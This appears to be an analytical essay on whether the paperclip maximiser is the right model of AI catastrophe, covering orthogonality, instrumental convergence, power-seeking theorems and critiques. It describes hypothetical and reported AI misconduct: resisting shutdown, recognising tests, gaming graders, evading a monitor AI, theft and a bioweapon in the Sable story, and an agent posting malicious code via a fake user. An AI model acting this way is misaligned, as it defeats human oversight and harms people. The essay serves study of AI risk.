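# Is the paperclip maximiser the right reference case for AI catastrophe?

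## What the paperclip maximiser is and what it is used for

The paperclip maximiser is an imagined superintelligence whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. In the usual telling, it outmanoeuvres everyone who tries to stop it, destroys humanity, and turns the Earth and then a growing part of space into paperclips. It bears people no ill will, but they might switch it off, and their bodies contain matter it could use. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published the example in 2003, and it has since become the standard picture of an existential catastrophe from AI, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. TDWI, in *The Thought Experiment Behind AI Alignment* (2026), credits it with more influence on AI safety research than nearly any other idea, but offers no way to measure that influence.

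The paperclip maximiser is an example of a misaligned optimiser, a capable system that consistently pursues a goal its makers did not want. Hardly anyone expects literal paperclips, but researchers disagree about whether a misaligned optimiser is the right reference case for AI catastrophe. Part of that disagreement comes from details that retellings of the story tend to leave out.

### Bostrom's machine, and who thought of it first

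*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) defines a superintelligence as an intellect far better than the best human brains in practically every field, including wisdom and social skills. Bostrom calls his treatment a "cartoonish sketch", and only two sentences of it mention paperclips. The first appears under the heading that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. There, Bostrom considers it perfectly possible for one machine to have serving humanity as its highest goal, with no wish to free itself, and for another to have paperclips as its sole goal and to "resist with all its might any attempt to alter this goal".

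Bostrom returns to the paperclip example when he discusses risks. In his example, a well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing the goal system, and their machine converts first the planet and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. In the same passage he worries about two less dramatic failures: a superintelligence that its creators build to serve only themselves, and one that brings about a false utopia, which seems attractive at first but lacks something essential to human flourishing.

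The programmers' mistake leads to the paperclip disaster only if several other things are true, and the paper argues for them separately. The step from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence may take days, which leaves little time to notice the error. The first superintelligence may have no rival and be able to defeat any attempt to block it. And it will keep the goal it started with. Bostrom argues for this last point by saying that if a machine whose top goal is X changed itself to want Y instead, X would become less likely, so the change would be a bad idea judged by its current goal. He offers this as reassurance that a friendly machine would stay friendly, but the argument applies equally to a machine whose goal is to make paperclips. It is restricted to minds with a definite and clearly identified top goal, which matters a good deal for the later debate. Bostrom says humans may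 not have such a goal, and he recommends that engineers build superintelligence so that it does.

The origin of the example is uncertain. On 11 March 2003, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote to the Extropians mailing list about hostile AIs with no admirable qualities except "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". His message is the earliest known public mention, and it came some months before Bostrom presented his paper at a conference in Baden-Baden. But authors submit conference papers long before they present them, so Bostrom may well have written his passage first. The paper cites Yudkowsky on other matters but credits nobody for the paperclips.

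When asked on Sam Harris's podcast who came up with the example, Yudkowsky answered "As far as I know, it's me", but added that it could still be Bostrom. MIRI published the transcript as *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"* (2018). Yudkowsky remembers an even earlier message of his own and in 2023 offered $200 to whoever could find it, apparently without result. The Alignment Forum's entry, *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, has also changed its attribution. According to its edit history, the first version credited Bostrom, a later one credited conversations between the two men, and the current one credits Yudkowsky, writing on the Extropians list. The attribution matters because the two men probably meant different things by the example.

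### Why a clever machine might want something stupid

The story rests on two general claims that Bostrom (2012) named and defined in *The Superintelligent Will*. One is the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, so the thesis can be drawn as a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other, where nearly every point is a possible mind. The paperclip machine is a point with very high intelligence and a trivial goal.

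Many people find this hard to accept because they think such an intelligent mind should see that paperclips are pointless. Yudkowsky (1998), who once held a similar view, argued in an email exchange that if an action really is the objectively moral one, people can trust superintelligent beings to be bound by the same reasoning. Bostrom replied that he was "not at all certain that being superintelligent implies being moral", and pointed to very intelligent humans who are also very wicked.

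By 2018 Yudkowsky was defending Bostrom's side with an argument of his own. He imagined a visitor from another dimension offering our civilisation a million dollars' worth of resources for every paperclip we made. We would become extremely good at making paperclips. We would go on harvesting food and doing science, since both help, and taking the job would not make us any stupider. A machine that values paperclips for their own sake, Yudkowsky says in MIRI's transcript, could be exactly as effective as a civilisation that makes them for pay. It only has to keep working out which action leads to the most paperclips, and then take it. In symbols, it picks the action a with the highest E[N | a], the expected value of the eventual number of paperclips N. Which action that is is a question of fact, and better reasoning gives better answers to it without considering whether paperclips are worth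 caring about.

The thesis is weaker than it may sound. By "intelligence" Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. He can therefore accept that a fully rational being would recognise moral truths and act on them, because a machine might still plan superbly without the faculty needed to do so. He also allows some exceptions. A very simple mind may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. Most importantly, the thesis is about which minds are possible and does not predict which ones people will build.

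In the same conversation, Harris put to Yudkowsky a doubt from the physicist David Deutsch that falls in that gap. Deutsch expects our AIs to resemble our descendants, with values continuous with ours, and thinks we would have to be remarkably stupid to build AIs without such values. Yudkowsky answers that definitions cannot settle what a class of computer systems will do when someone switches them on. That is right, but the orthogonality thesis cannot settle it either. Bostrom makes a separate engineering claim that an AI with a simple goal, like counting grains of sand, would be easier to build than one with humanlike values. Whether that is true depends on how people actually make AI systems.

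### Why the goal hardly matters

The other general claim, instrumental convergence, is that very different final goals give reasons for the same means. Bostrom lists five such means, and the paperclip machine has a use for each. It has reason to stay in operation, because it makes no paperclips once it is switched off. It has reason to protect its goal from editing, by the argument about X and Y. Greater intelligence would help it choose better plans, and better technology would get more paperclips out of each tonne of metal. It also has reason to acquire matter and energy, which are useful for nearly anything, and collecting more of both takes very little effort once it can launch probes that copy themselves.

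Replace paperclips with decimals of pi and nothing in the list changes. Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, had a version in which a machine with the task of solving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the prime numbers, takes over the Earth's resources to build supercomputers. Yudkowsky's short statement of the point, which the economist Bryan Caplan quoted in order to reply to it in Caplan (2016), is that a paperclip maximiser "doesn't hate you but you're made out of atoms" that it can use. (Caplan agreed that AIs are not automatically nice. He found the wording of the orthogonality thesis too full of jargon to say whether he accepted the rest of it.)

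Giving the machine a modest goal would not necessarily prevent this. Bostrom considers a machine that has to make just 32 paperclips. After making them, it is, say, 99.9% sure that it has made 32 good ones, and another round of checking would raise that to 99.99%. If the machine has no other goal and no penalty for checking, even this tiny gain is a reason to continue, so it keeps checking and acquiring equipment to check with. The trouble in this example comes more from maximising an expected value with no penalty for further effort than from the size of the goal.

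Bostrom also qualifies this thesis. For a machine among rivals of similar strength, expansion may take too many resources to be worthwhile, or the territory may already be taken. An agent may also sometimes have reason to change its own goals, for instance so that others will trust it to keep a bargain. Knowing the convergent means does not allow anyone to predict particular actions. How far the thesis holds for real systems is contested. Bostrom uses it to warn that a machine may behave well for as long as cooperation yields more paperclips, and he expects its conduct to change at once when cooperation no longer does so.

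According to the two theses, a superintelligence could have a worthless goal, and such a goal would probably make it dangerous. Neither thesis covers how it would get that goal, and the paperclip story has two incompatible explanations.

### Two stories about where the goal comes from

In the popular reading, the AI does what people asked it to do, which was to make paperclips. In the LessWrong post *The Flaw in the Paperclip Maximizer Thought Experiment*, a man called John asks an AI called Mary for as many paperclips as she can get. She empties his bank account, trades Bitcoin, opens factories, melts down the Eiffel Tower, and finally releases a bioweapon so that nobody can switch her off before she has finished. Mary did what John asked, and the fault lay in his request. This is called goal misspecification, in which a system pursues the goal it was given or rewarded for, but that goal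 was badly chosen.

Yudkowsky says he meant something else. In MIRI's transcript, he recalls answering people who thought that humans should not stand in the way of whatever smarter beings create, because it was bound to be worthwhile. He feared that a powerful AI would end up with a "randomly rolled" goal, best satisfied by some tiny molecular shape that happens to look like a paperclip. In this version, the researchers who build the first general AI know better than to ask for paperclips. They try to give it a sensible goal, but it learns a worthless one. This is goal misgeneralisation, where the system learns a different goal from the one its training was meant to teach. Many writers call this failure inner misalignment and the other one outer misalignment. In the LessWrong post's example, John asks for ten paperclips, or for a holiday in Bali, and Mary ignores him and makes mountains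 of paperclips.

The difference affects which precautions could work. If the danger came from careless requests, more careful ones would reduce it, and a well-drafted set of laws for robots might be enough to prevent it. But no wording helps if the system never adopts the intended goal.

In October 2022 Yudkowsky complained on Twitter about the popular reading, calling it "exactly the misunderstanding I'm complaining about" and its lesson "false and not valuable". The Alignment Forum's wiki entry is now called "squiggle maximiser", after the molecular shapes, and explains that many people had taken the old name to mean an AI instructed to manufacture paperclips. Some readers objected to the change, arguing that the popular story is a different idea with its own use and that a new label should not erase it.

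The popular reading has some support in the early texts and is not simply a garbled version of Yudkowsky's. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom describes programmers who make a mistake in designing a goal, and he ends the passage with a warning to be careful what we wish for, though even his programmers do not ask for paperclips. In his message of March 2003, Yudkowsky does not explain how the machine acquired its goal. He says only that the goal looks stupid to us because of our "full moral architectures". The evidence for what he originally intended is his own account, which may be accurate but came some fifteen years later.

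A single example can also illustrate both failures. In one of Yudkowsky's, repeated on the Alignment Forum, an AI covers the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. Its makers may have wanted happiness but chosen a bad goal by using smiles as the measure. Or they may have trained it on photographs of smiling people, and it learned the wrong category, one that includes microscopic drawings of a smile.

### How developers make AI systems now

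Both stories date from a time when it was natural to imagine programmers writing a goal into a machine. Today's leading systems are large language models, and developers don't write goals into them in this way. They first train a model to predict the next word across an enormous quantity of text. They then train it on examples of questions and answers, so that it continues a user's text with a reply. Next, they use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

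The developers therefore choose only the text and the scores, and any goal the model has is a result of training on them. Misspecification can occur when the scores reward the wrong thing, and misgeneralisation when the scores are right but the model learns a different aim that also scored well in training. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, the Washington think tank CSIS points out that each layer of training makes it harder to explain a model's behaviour, and considers it unproven that models can form a stable objective of undermining human control.

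### Teaching, forecasting and planning

A threat model is a step-by-step account of how AI could cause a catastrophe, from the building of the system to the harm. In Bostrom's, roughly, programmers misdesign a goal, the machine becomes superintelligent within days, nothing can rival it, it defends its goal, and it uses up the planet. Yudkowsky's is the same except that it starts with a failure of training. A reference case is the scenario people refer to when they explain a danger, judge its likelihood and plan defences. A scenario can suit one of these purposes but not another.

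The paperclip maximiser doesn't have to be likely to be useful for teaching. The journalist Angela Chen, who credits the example to Bostrom, wrote in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?* (2014) that he made it up to expose flaws in how people imagine superintelligence, especially the habit of picturing a clever human. An older version of the LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer* entry explains that paperclips were chosen because nobody is likely to build such a machine and because they stir no feelings, whereas curing cancer or winning wars would. The example's silliness is therefore an advantage in teaching. The relevant complaint about a teaching example is that it gives students the wrong idea, and Yudkowsky makes this complaint about the popular reading.

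If the paperclip maximiser is used as a forecast, the scenario, or at least its general type, has to resemble what will probably happen, and each step of the threat model needs evidence. Bostrom claims only that the paperclip machine is "perfectly possible" when he introduces it, which is enough for a lesson but far too little for a forecast. Deutsch's doubt about which machines people will build applies to the forecast. Even if he is entirely right, the example still shows that intelligence does not guarantee good values.

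The scenario can also be used for planning, where its value depends on more than how likely it is. Engineers design a sea wall for a flood they do not expect in any given year, because a wall that holds against that flood will also hold against lesser ones. An unlikely AI scenario could likewise be a sound basis for defences if preparing for it also protected against other failures. Even a likely scenario could be a bad basis if it drew effort away from everything else. In 2003, Bostrom concluded from the danger of a wrong top goal that designers should give a superintelligence philanthropic values and an explicit goal structure. He also thought the overall risk would be lowest if people built it, with great care, as soon as possible, since it could then protect them from advanced nanotechnology. Someone could accept what the paperclip example is meant to show about minds and still reject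 every part of that plan.

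## The case for keeping a simple misaligned optimiser as the baseline

People who want to keep the misaligned optimiser as the baseline are defending a four-step argument, and seldom care about the paperclips themselves. First, the largest technology companies are trying to build AI that is better than people at almost every task of economic or military importance, and they will probably succeed unless somebody stops them. Second, many of these systems will pursue goals in the world, because a system that can run a factory is worth more than one that only gives good advice about running it. Third, developers cannot specify or verify those goals; they can only train a system, look at how it behaves, and hope it has the goals they intended. Fourth, people may therefore end up sharing the world with minds that have different goals from theirs and are better at achieving them.

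This four-step argument leaves out much of Bostrom's 2003 scenario. It doesn't require anyone to make a silly mistake, the goal to be simple, the machine to have no rivals, or superintelligence to arrive in days rather than years. Every extra detail in a forecast is another thing that can turn out false, and this version has few of them. However, the four steps show only that things could go very badly, so anyone claiming that they probably will needs further support.

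### Why a useful machine would be a stubborn one

*The Problem*, an essay MIRI published on its website in February 2025 and on LessWrong that August, gives human extinction as the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments intervene soon and aggressively.

Part of MIRI's argument is about ability. MIRI sees no reason for AI progress to stop at the human level, since transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and AlphaGo Zero, a Go program, went from knowing nothing to surpassing every human player in three days. The more interesting part is about goals. MIRI says a system shows goal-oriented behaviour if it persistently changes the world in ways that yield a specific long-term outcome, whether or not it has anything like desires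 or feelings. The chess program Stockfish does this on a chessboard. *The Problem* argues that solving problems over a long period is essentially the same as behaving this way. Plans keep going wrong, so a system that can finish a project lasting months must be good at anticipating trouble and returning to its objective. If the objective is to move a ball up a hill, a person standing in the way is an obstacle in the same sense as a wall, and so is an attempt to switch the machine off or edit its goal.

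This argument starts from the tasks that customers will pay for and makes no reference to how the machine works inside. It would apply equally to a hand-written program, a language model, or a design nobody has thought of yet, so its proponents say the baseline does not depend on how people build AI.

A good builder finishes houses in spite of bad weather and late deliveries, but still stops work when the owner cancels the contract. Persisting against obstacles is compatible with accepting correction if the builder's aim includes the owner's consent. MIRI argues that developers have no reliable way to give a superintelligence such an aim. Engineers "grow" a neural network without understanding the result, a system can pass an ethics test without sharing the values it describes, and training against dangerous-looking thoughts may only teach the system to hide them. MIRI considers inner misalignment,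 where a system doesn't adopt the goal its developers intended, a more basic problem than choosing a bad goal, because developers cannot yet choose a system's goal at all.

The last step in the argument is that a wrong goal would be lethal. *The Problem* argues that most goals a superintelligence could have would be very bad for people, and that most states of the world it might try to bring about are incompatible with human life. That may well be true of possible goals in general, but training does not select among them at random, and a goal can be slightly wrong or very wrong.

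### Dividing a hundred units

To calculate how wrong the goal has to be, suppose a machine divides 100 units of resources between paperclips (p) and human needs (h), so that p + h = 100.

| What the machine maximises | Units for humans | What decides the result |
|---|---|---|
| p + 0.1h | 0 | Each unit is worth as much as the one before |
| ln p + 0.1 ln h | about 9 | Each further unit is worth less |
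| p alone, or ln p alone | 0 | Human needs have no weight |

In the first case the machine gives some weight to human needs. But moving a unit from people to paperclips loses 0.1 and gains 1, and this is as true of the last unit as of the first, so it moves them all. A weight of 0.99 on human needs would lead to the same result. Because the value per unit is constant, humans get nothing if their weight is even slightly lower than that of paperclips.

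The logarithms in the second case remove that assumption. One more unit now adds 1/p if spent on paperclips and 0.1/h if spent on humans, and the machine does best where these are equal, at h = 0.1p. That gives humans 100 × 0.1/1.1, or about 9.1 units. If the machine controlled 10,000 units, they would get about 909. So when returns diminish, even a faint concern for people leaves them with substantial resources. In the third case, the machine has no concern for people, so diminishing returns make no difference.

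Defenders of the baseline can accept the second case and still doubt that it would help, partly because h has to stand for what people need, not just something related to it. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, imagine a chatbot called Mink whose makers train it to maximise user engagement. Scott Alexander (2025) goes through their variations in *Book Review*. In their toy example, a superintelligent Mink cages people and makes them chat all day while appearing delighted. With one complication, it prefers artificial chat partners, so it kills the humans and builds better ones. With another, strings of nonsense set off its engagement detector more strongly than conversation does. They compare this to evolution, which selected people for spreading their genes and produced people who use contraception. A Mink with diminishing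 returns might still set aside its nine units but spend them on nonsense strings.

Nine units may also be too few. If keeping the planet habitable takes 20, people die anyway. Even if nine are enough, humanity has still lost nine tenths of what it might have had. Another participant in the LessWrong discussion of *The Problem* says that Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety group Redwood Research, thinks it would be very bad, mostly because of the resources lost, if misaligned AIs kept a token human population alive and controlled nearly everything else.

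### What the power-seeking theorems prove

In 2015 Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares published a counterpart to the linear case, modelling a universe of separate regions and an agent that adds up the value it sees in each. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024) sets out their results. If the agent is indifferent to a region, it loses nothing by exploiting it, provided this returns at least the resources it puts in. It strictly prefers to exploit the region if the proceeds raise the total elsewhere. If it cares about the region, but never by more than some amount c, it will still exploit the region once the gain elsewhere exceeds c. In their example, the Bit Universe, the agent can use up a bit in one region for the energy to switch on a bit in another, and it gives each region's working bits a fixed weight. If the weights are 1 for its favourite region and 0.1 for ours, the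 agent gains 0.9 for each bit it moves from ours to its favourite, as with the paperclips.

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, thinks this is correct but not very surprising. The weights come from outside the model, presumably from the designers. If the designers give the human region a weight of 1.1, the same reasoning implies that all hundred units go to humans. He also suggests fixes, such as capping the agent's utility, making it risk-averse, or multiplying the value of each act by the probability that people would judge it not to be a moral catastrophe.

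A limit on utility helps only if the machine already gives people some weight. Bostrom's machine had the limited goal of making 32 paperclips and still kept acquiring equipment. For MIRI, the difficulty was always in getting a trained system to adopt 1.1, not in writing it down. But Thorstad can fairly reply that this is a claim about training, and that the theorems contribute nothing to it.

Alexander Turner and colleagues took a different approach in 2021, which did not require them to choose the goal. They defined the power of a state s as the average, over the rewards an agent might have, of how well it could do from there:

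Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V* is the total reward of the best available plan, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. R is the reward for the present state, which they subtract because power concerns the future. They then proved that, for most ways of assigning rewards to states, a state with more options has at least as much power as one with fewer, and that actions leading to more options tend to be the best ones.

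A toy case shows what "most" means. A machine can enter either a shutdown state, which it can never leave, or a room with two states, where it can settle in either one. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these three states in six orders. Shutdown has the highest reward in two of them, so a patient machine avoids shutdown in the other four. With 99 states in the room, it would avoid shutdown in 99% of the orders.

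From this, Turner and colleagues conjectured that the best plans tend to accumulate resources at the expense of everyone else. Thorstad points out that they did not prove this. He also separates three claims that are easy to confuse: that power would help an agent reach its goals, that the agent will pursue power, and that it will pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He uses himself as an example. Money would help him with many of his aims, but he does not rob banks, because he cares about other things as well.

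Thorstad's best objection is to the counting. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states in which the machine counts sheep and from which it can never return. By the same theorem, most assignments of reward now send the machine to Dreamland. If such counts predict what real machines will do, adding a Dreamland is an easy way to make them safe. If a clever machine would instead see Dreamland as shutdown divided into more states, then the number of states is a poor guide to its behaviour, and the result about shutdown is weak evidence too. Thorstad adds that most rearrangements of the true moral values would also count against helping an old lady, but that is no reason to expect decent people to mug her.

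The philosopher Dmitri Gallow reaches a mixed verdict by a different argument. As Thorstad reports it, if one assumes little about an agent's designers, Gallow finds support for only a few of the supposedly convergent means: keeping options open, keeping one's present goals, and leaving less of the future to chance. Acquiring power over people is not among them. Removing humanity might even reduce an agent's options, since it would leave fewer other agents to deal with. A bias towards keeping options open is also weaker than a wish to keep as many open as possible.

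### What defenders answer

Gallow's result has its own weakness. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, observe that his negative findings assume an AI whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, whereas developers train systems to do profitable work. Money and staying in operation are more useful to an AI whose goal is to run a company or win a war than to one whose goal is to sit still. Bales and colleagues advise both sides to pay more attention to the goals that future systems are likely to have. They also mention that people might deliberately give an AI power-seeking goals, which would explain its power-seeking without a theorem.

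A second answer is to concede more. On this view, the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence are true as Bostrom stated them, but early writers applied them too literally, as if two facts about possible minds nearly amounted to a forecast. The remaining worry is that if people build systems more powerful than themselves, and the systems' goals differ from theirs in some way that matters, people will not be able to stop the systems. It may also be hard to make sure the goals do not differ in this way. This worry does not depend on sudden jumps in capability or single-minded machines.

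I find no fault with that reply as logic, but it changes what the baseline can support.

The possibility that small divergences might matter justifies concern and research, but not a 90% probability of catastrophe. To support that estimate, MIRI also needs its claim that present training will leave a superintelligence with goals that give people almost no weight, and only evidence about trained systems can settle that claim.

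Thorstad makes the same point about morality. Existing systems already reproduce a wide range of human moral judgements, so nobody can assume that a superintelligence would fail to understand why disempowering humanity is wrong. Defenders can repeat Bostrom's reply that some intelligent people are wicked, and Bales and colleagues add that self-examination did not make such people better. Thorstad replies that everyone has imperfect morals, so defenders must show why a superintelligence's moral defects would be so severe.

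### An opponent that can recognise a test

Defenders of the misaligned optimiser as a baseline argue that it differs from hazards such as earthquakes because it might wait to cause harm until no one is inspecting it. Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI, founded the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, emphasised this in his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. As Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, he described an AI that recruits human allies and plays people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government tried to shut it down, it could spread so much confusion that the public would not know whether to blame the AI, the government or a technology company. He also said that systems can notice when someone is testing them, which makes good behaviour in a test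 weaker evidence of good behaviour afterwards.

A simple misaligned optimiser is a demanding baseline because it would try to get round safeguards. A safeguard that works only while the system makes no such effort would fail at once. Passing this test doesn't show that a safeguard would also help against dangers that involve no opponent.

Christiano began the lectures with what he called his most important sentence, that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He puts that risk at "something like a coin flip" if development goes as fast as possible. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursuing goals are in charge on Earth as humans are now, and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die,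 and believes a takeover would end human self-determination even if they did not.

The machine in this warning gets its goal from training rather than from a programmer's mistake. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports the worry that training rewards a model for scoring well on its task rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Helping people and scoring well mostly coincide while people can check the work. Once a system can fool the grader or take control of the scoring, it can score well without helping. A system that cares about the score then has reason to cheat in this way and to prevent anyone from correcting it. This is instrumental convergence again, with the score in place of the paperclips. Christiano's illustration was a Claude agent in a UK AI Security Institute evaluation that posted malicious code on GitHub and then invented a second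 user to persuade the code's maintainers to accept it.

Christiano's figures are one expert's judgement, and they are less extreme than MIRI's. In *Paul Christiano* (2026), an interview by Dwarkesh Patel, he put the risk of takeover over the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers race ahead without precautions. He gave superintelligence about a one in three chance of arriving within a year if nobody slows down. If a takeover in that time would require superintelligence, the racing figures imply a more than 30% chance of takeover once superintelligence exists. That is alarming, but it is not the near-certainty of *The Problem*. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that he was speaking as a private citizen and not for the board.

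Much of the gap depends on how far people can learn from weaker systems. In the discussion under *The Problem*, Yudkowsky compares AI to a dragon growing up in a city. He argues that whatever its keepers learn while it is small has to hold the first time it is strong enough to burn the city down, whether it grows up in a day or a decade. He imagines two dozen things changing between the safe period and the dangerous one. If the keepers see early signs of twelve and foresee another six, the remaining six will still surprise them.

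Shlegeris agrees that no plan removes all the risk, but denies that a change of circumstances makes failure likely. For example, a machine built in America usually works in Australia. He would worry about an AI that acts against its keepers, because the problems they miss would then be the ones that let it win. So the argument from a single critical try also depends on the AI being an opponent, and is much weaker if it isn't one. Christiano, whom another participant quotes, takes a middle position. He holds that people do have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but can still learn a good deal from earlier experiments and failures.

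### One story of extinction

The middle part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* tells one story in detail. As Alexander summarises it, a company called DeepAI runs its new model, Sable, on all its processors at once to solve hard mathematics problems. DeepAI has forbidden Sable to improve itself and has a smaller AI watching it, but Sable drifts into a way of thinking that the smaller AI does not recognise. Sable arranges for its new aims to carry over into the weaker version that DeepAI releases to the public. Copies of that version steal the original model, recruit people (some of whom believe Sable is their boyfriend), and pay for computing with stolen cryptocurrency.

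Sable still needs people to maintain the data centres, so it does not kill everyone at once. It also puts off becoming fully superintelligent because it is not sure that its successor would share its goals. (The legal scholar Peter Salib has used the same difficulty to argue that self-improvement is not a convergent goal.) It releases a virus that feels like a mild cold but, a month later, causes an average of twelve cancers per infected person. Desperate for cures, people hand over computing power and let AI run more and more of the economy. Once Sable has solved its own alignment problem and no longer needs people, it kills them directly or lets them die from the side effects of its industry, such as oceans boiling from waste heat.

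Yudkowsky and Soares present all this as an example and say that nobody can know how it would really go. A weak chess player can be sure of losing to Stockfish without being able to predict any of its moves, and if he could predict them all, he would play as well as it does. Similarly, *The Problem* claims that not knowing the details of what a superintelligence would do is no reason to think a good outcome as likely as a bad one. A story therefore only needs to show one way software might kill people, for readers who cannot see how it could. Showing that this particular way would fail does little to show that there are no others.

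Alexander, who puts the chance of doom below 25%, thinks the story is weak. Sable suddenly becomes much more capable through a fictional technique for getting smarter by using more processors, and he complains that this conveniently supplies the assumption on which Yudkowsky and Soares differ from more moderate forecasters. He also thinks the hacking and the plague answer objections from around 2005, when people insisted that nobody would ever let an AI near the internet or a factory. He prefers *AI 2027*, a scenario he worked on, in which an AI gradually becomes misaligned during testing and people give it control of the economy because that makes commercial sense.

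A critic in the discussion under *The Problem* had a similar complaint about the essay. Suppose you fear an invasion of the United States and do not know which coast it will come from. A larger army may be the right answer either way, but you should not tell people that the enemy will land in the east. The same applies to whether AI improves suddenly or gradually, which affects the odds of takeover. One participant thought takeover would be about a third as likely if people had three years to work with AIs of roughly human ability before superintelligence arrived.

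## The case that it pictures the wrong kind of machine

MIRI's estimate depends on what training produces inside a machine, and many critics think that training now produces something quite unlike a paperclip maximiser. Several of them still expect AI to cause trouble of another kind, and the most prominent of these runs an AI company that spends heavily on preventing it.

### Machines that learn from human writing

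AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025), an essay by Peter Salib and a co-author, argues against a stronger version of the orthogonality thesis than Bostrom's, in which a powerful AI's goal is like a random draw from all possible goals, few of which leave room for people. Salib and his co-author reply that a language model gets its intelligence mostly by imitating human text, so its goals should roughly match those of the people it imitates. They say that language models do seem to have vaguely human goals in conversation. They add that the models haven't become maximisers as their reasoning improved, though the old arguments suggested they would. As an example, they say nobody can picture Claude 4 or GPT-5 counting and recounting its paperclips until it has used up the world.

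The argument works well against the random draw. It is weaker where the essay suggests that the models' behaviour refutes worries about instrumental convergence, because a system with little power has few chances to show what it would do with more. The essay also cites Gallow's doubts about convergent power-seeking, but *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) points out that critics like Gallow have found that the claim lacks support, not that it is false.

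Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, goes further, arguing that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models at all. The words a model is likely to choose next depend on the values of the people who wrote its training text. It may well continue "Killing innocent people is" with "evil", but practically never with "a type of motor sport". Heylighen imagines asking a very intelligent model to design a system that maximises paperclip production. The model might suggest new molecular techniques, including some that could in principle turn living tissue into paperclips. But he puts the probability that it would propose using people at zero, except perhaps if it was trained on the commentaries on Bostrom. His reason is that the model picks each step for being plausible in context as well as for leading to more paperclips.

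That exception matters more than Heylighen allows. Human writing includes murder plots, war propaganda and fiction about machines that turn on their makers. A model that could imitate only decent people would predict such text badly. According to Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a network that predicts text well has to simulate the human-like characters in it, including science-fiction robots. Anthropic compares such a network to an author who must work out what each character believes and wants. Imitation therefore gives a model many human-like characters, including villains, and which of them it plays depends on later training.

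Heylighen's second argument would apply to any AI. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10,000^500 = 10^2000 possible versions, too many for any computer to score. A machine that judged every action only by its effect on the number of paperclips would face the same problem, and it would be worse if the machine also tried to remove every obstacle, from termites to meteorites. People and language models cope because they have learned a great many values that narrow down what is relevant before they start to search. The argument shows that nobody can build a perfect maximiser, but a machine can pursue a single goal without being perfect. Stockfish, for example, plays only to win, though it cannot examine every possible game of chess and uses good rules of thumb to search a small part of them.

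### How close a copy has to be

Defenders of the paperclip maximiser can grant that a model's goals resemble ours and still expect disaster, because they think human value is fragile. In Yudkowsky's example, if a list of human values were complete except for boredom, the best possible future by that list might be one perfect moment repeated for ever.

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, thinks that leaving out a single value, such as boredom, is the wrong kind of error to worry about. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), she argues that one could equally call human faces fragile, since a face without a nose is nothing like a face. Yet programs that learn faces from photographs almost never leave out the nose. A child drawing from memory might forget it, just as a person writing down values from memory might forget boredom, but writing values down that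 way seemed closer to the plan for AI in 2009 than it does now. Grace also asks for a concrete example of values that are close enough to ours to survive a lot of training and yet disastrous.

A short calculation supports her up to a point. Let U be the score we would give each outcome and U′ the machine's score, and suppose the two never differ by more than ε. Call our favourite outcome a and the machine's favourite b. Then

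U(b) ≥ U′(b) − ε ≥ U′(a) − ε ≥ U(a) − 2ε

so the machine's choice is at most 2ε worse than ours. Small errors do only small harm if they are small everywhere.

A face generator is accurate for the sorts of faces in its training photographs, but not necessarily everywhere, and it isn't used to find the most beautiful object that could possibly exist. A superintelligence would be choosing among outcomes that resemble nothing in its training, and it would look for those with the highest scores, which are also where its scores are most likely to be too high. Grace acknowledges a worse case, and her optimism depends on avoiding it. Training could accidentally produce a system that understands its situation and only pretends to have the intended values, and its real values could then be almost anything.

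### When training goes beyond imitation

Salib and his co-author do not claim that imitation will last. The AI Frontiers essay notes that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 go through a second phase of training that rewards correct answers in fields like mathematics, where a program can check them. DeepMind trained AlphaZero in a similar way, and that game-playing program's strategies can be incomprehensible to people. If imitation made the early models humanlike, this second phase may push later ones back towards what the essay calls "alien optimizers".

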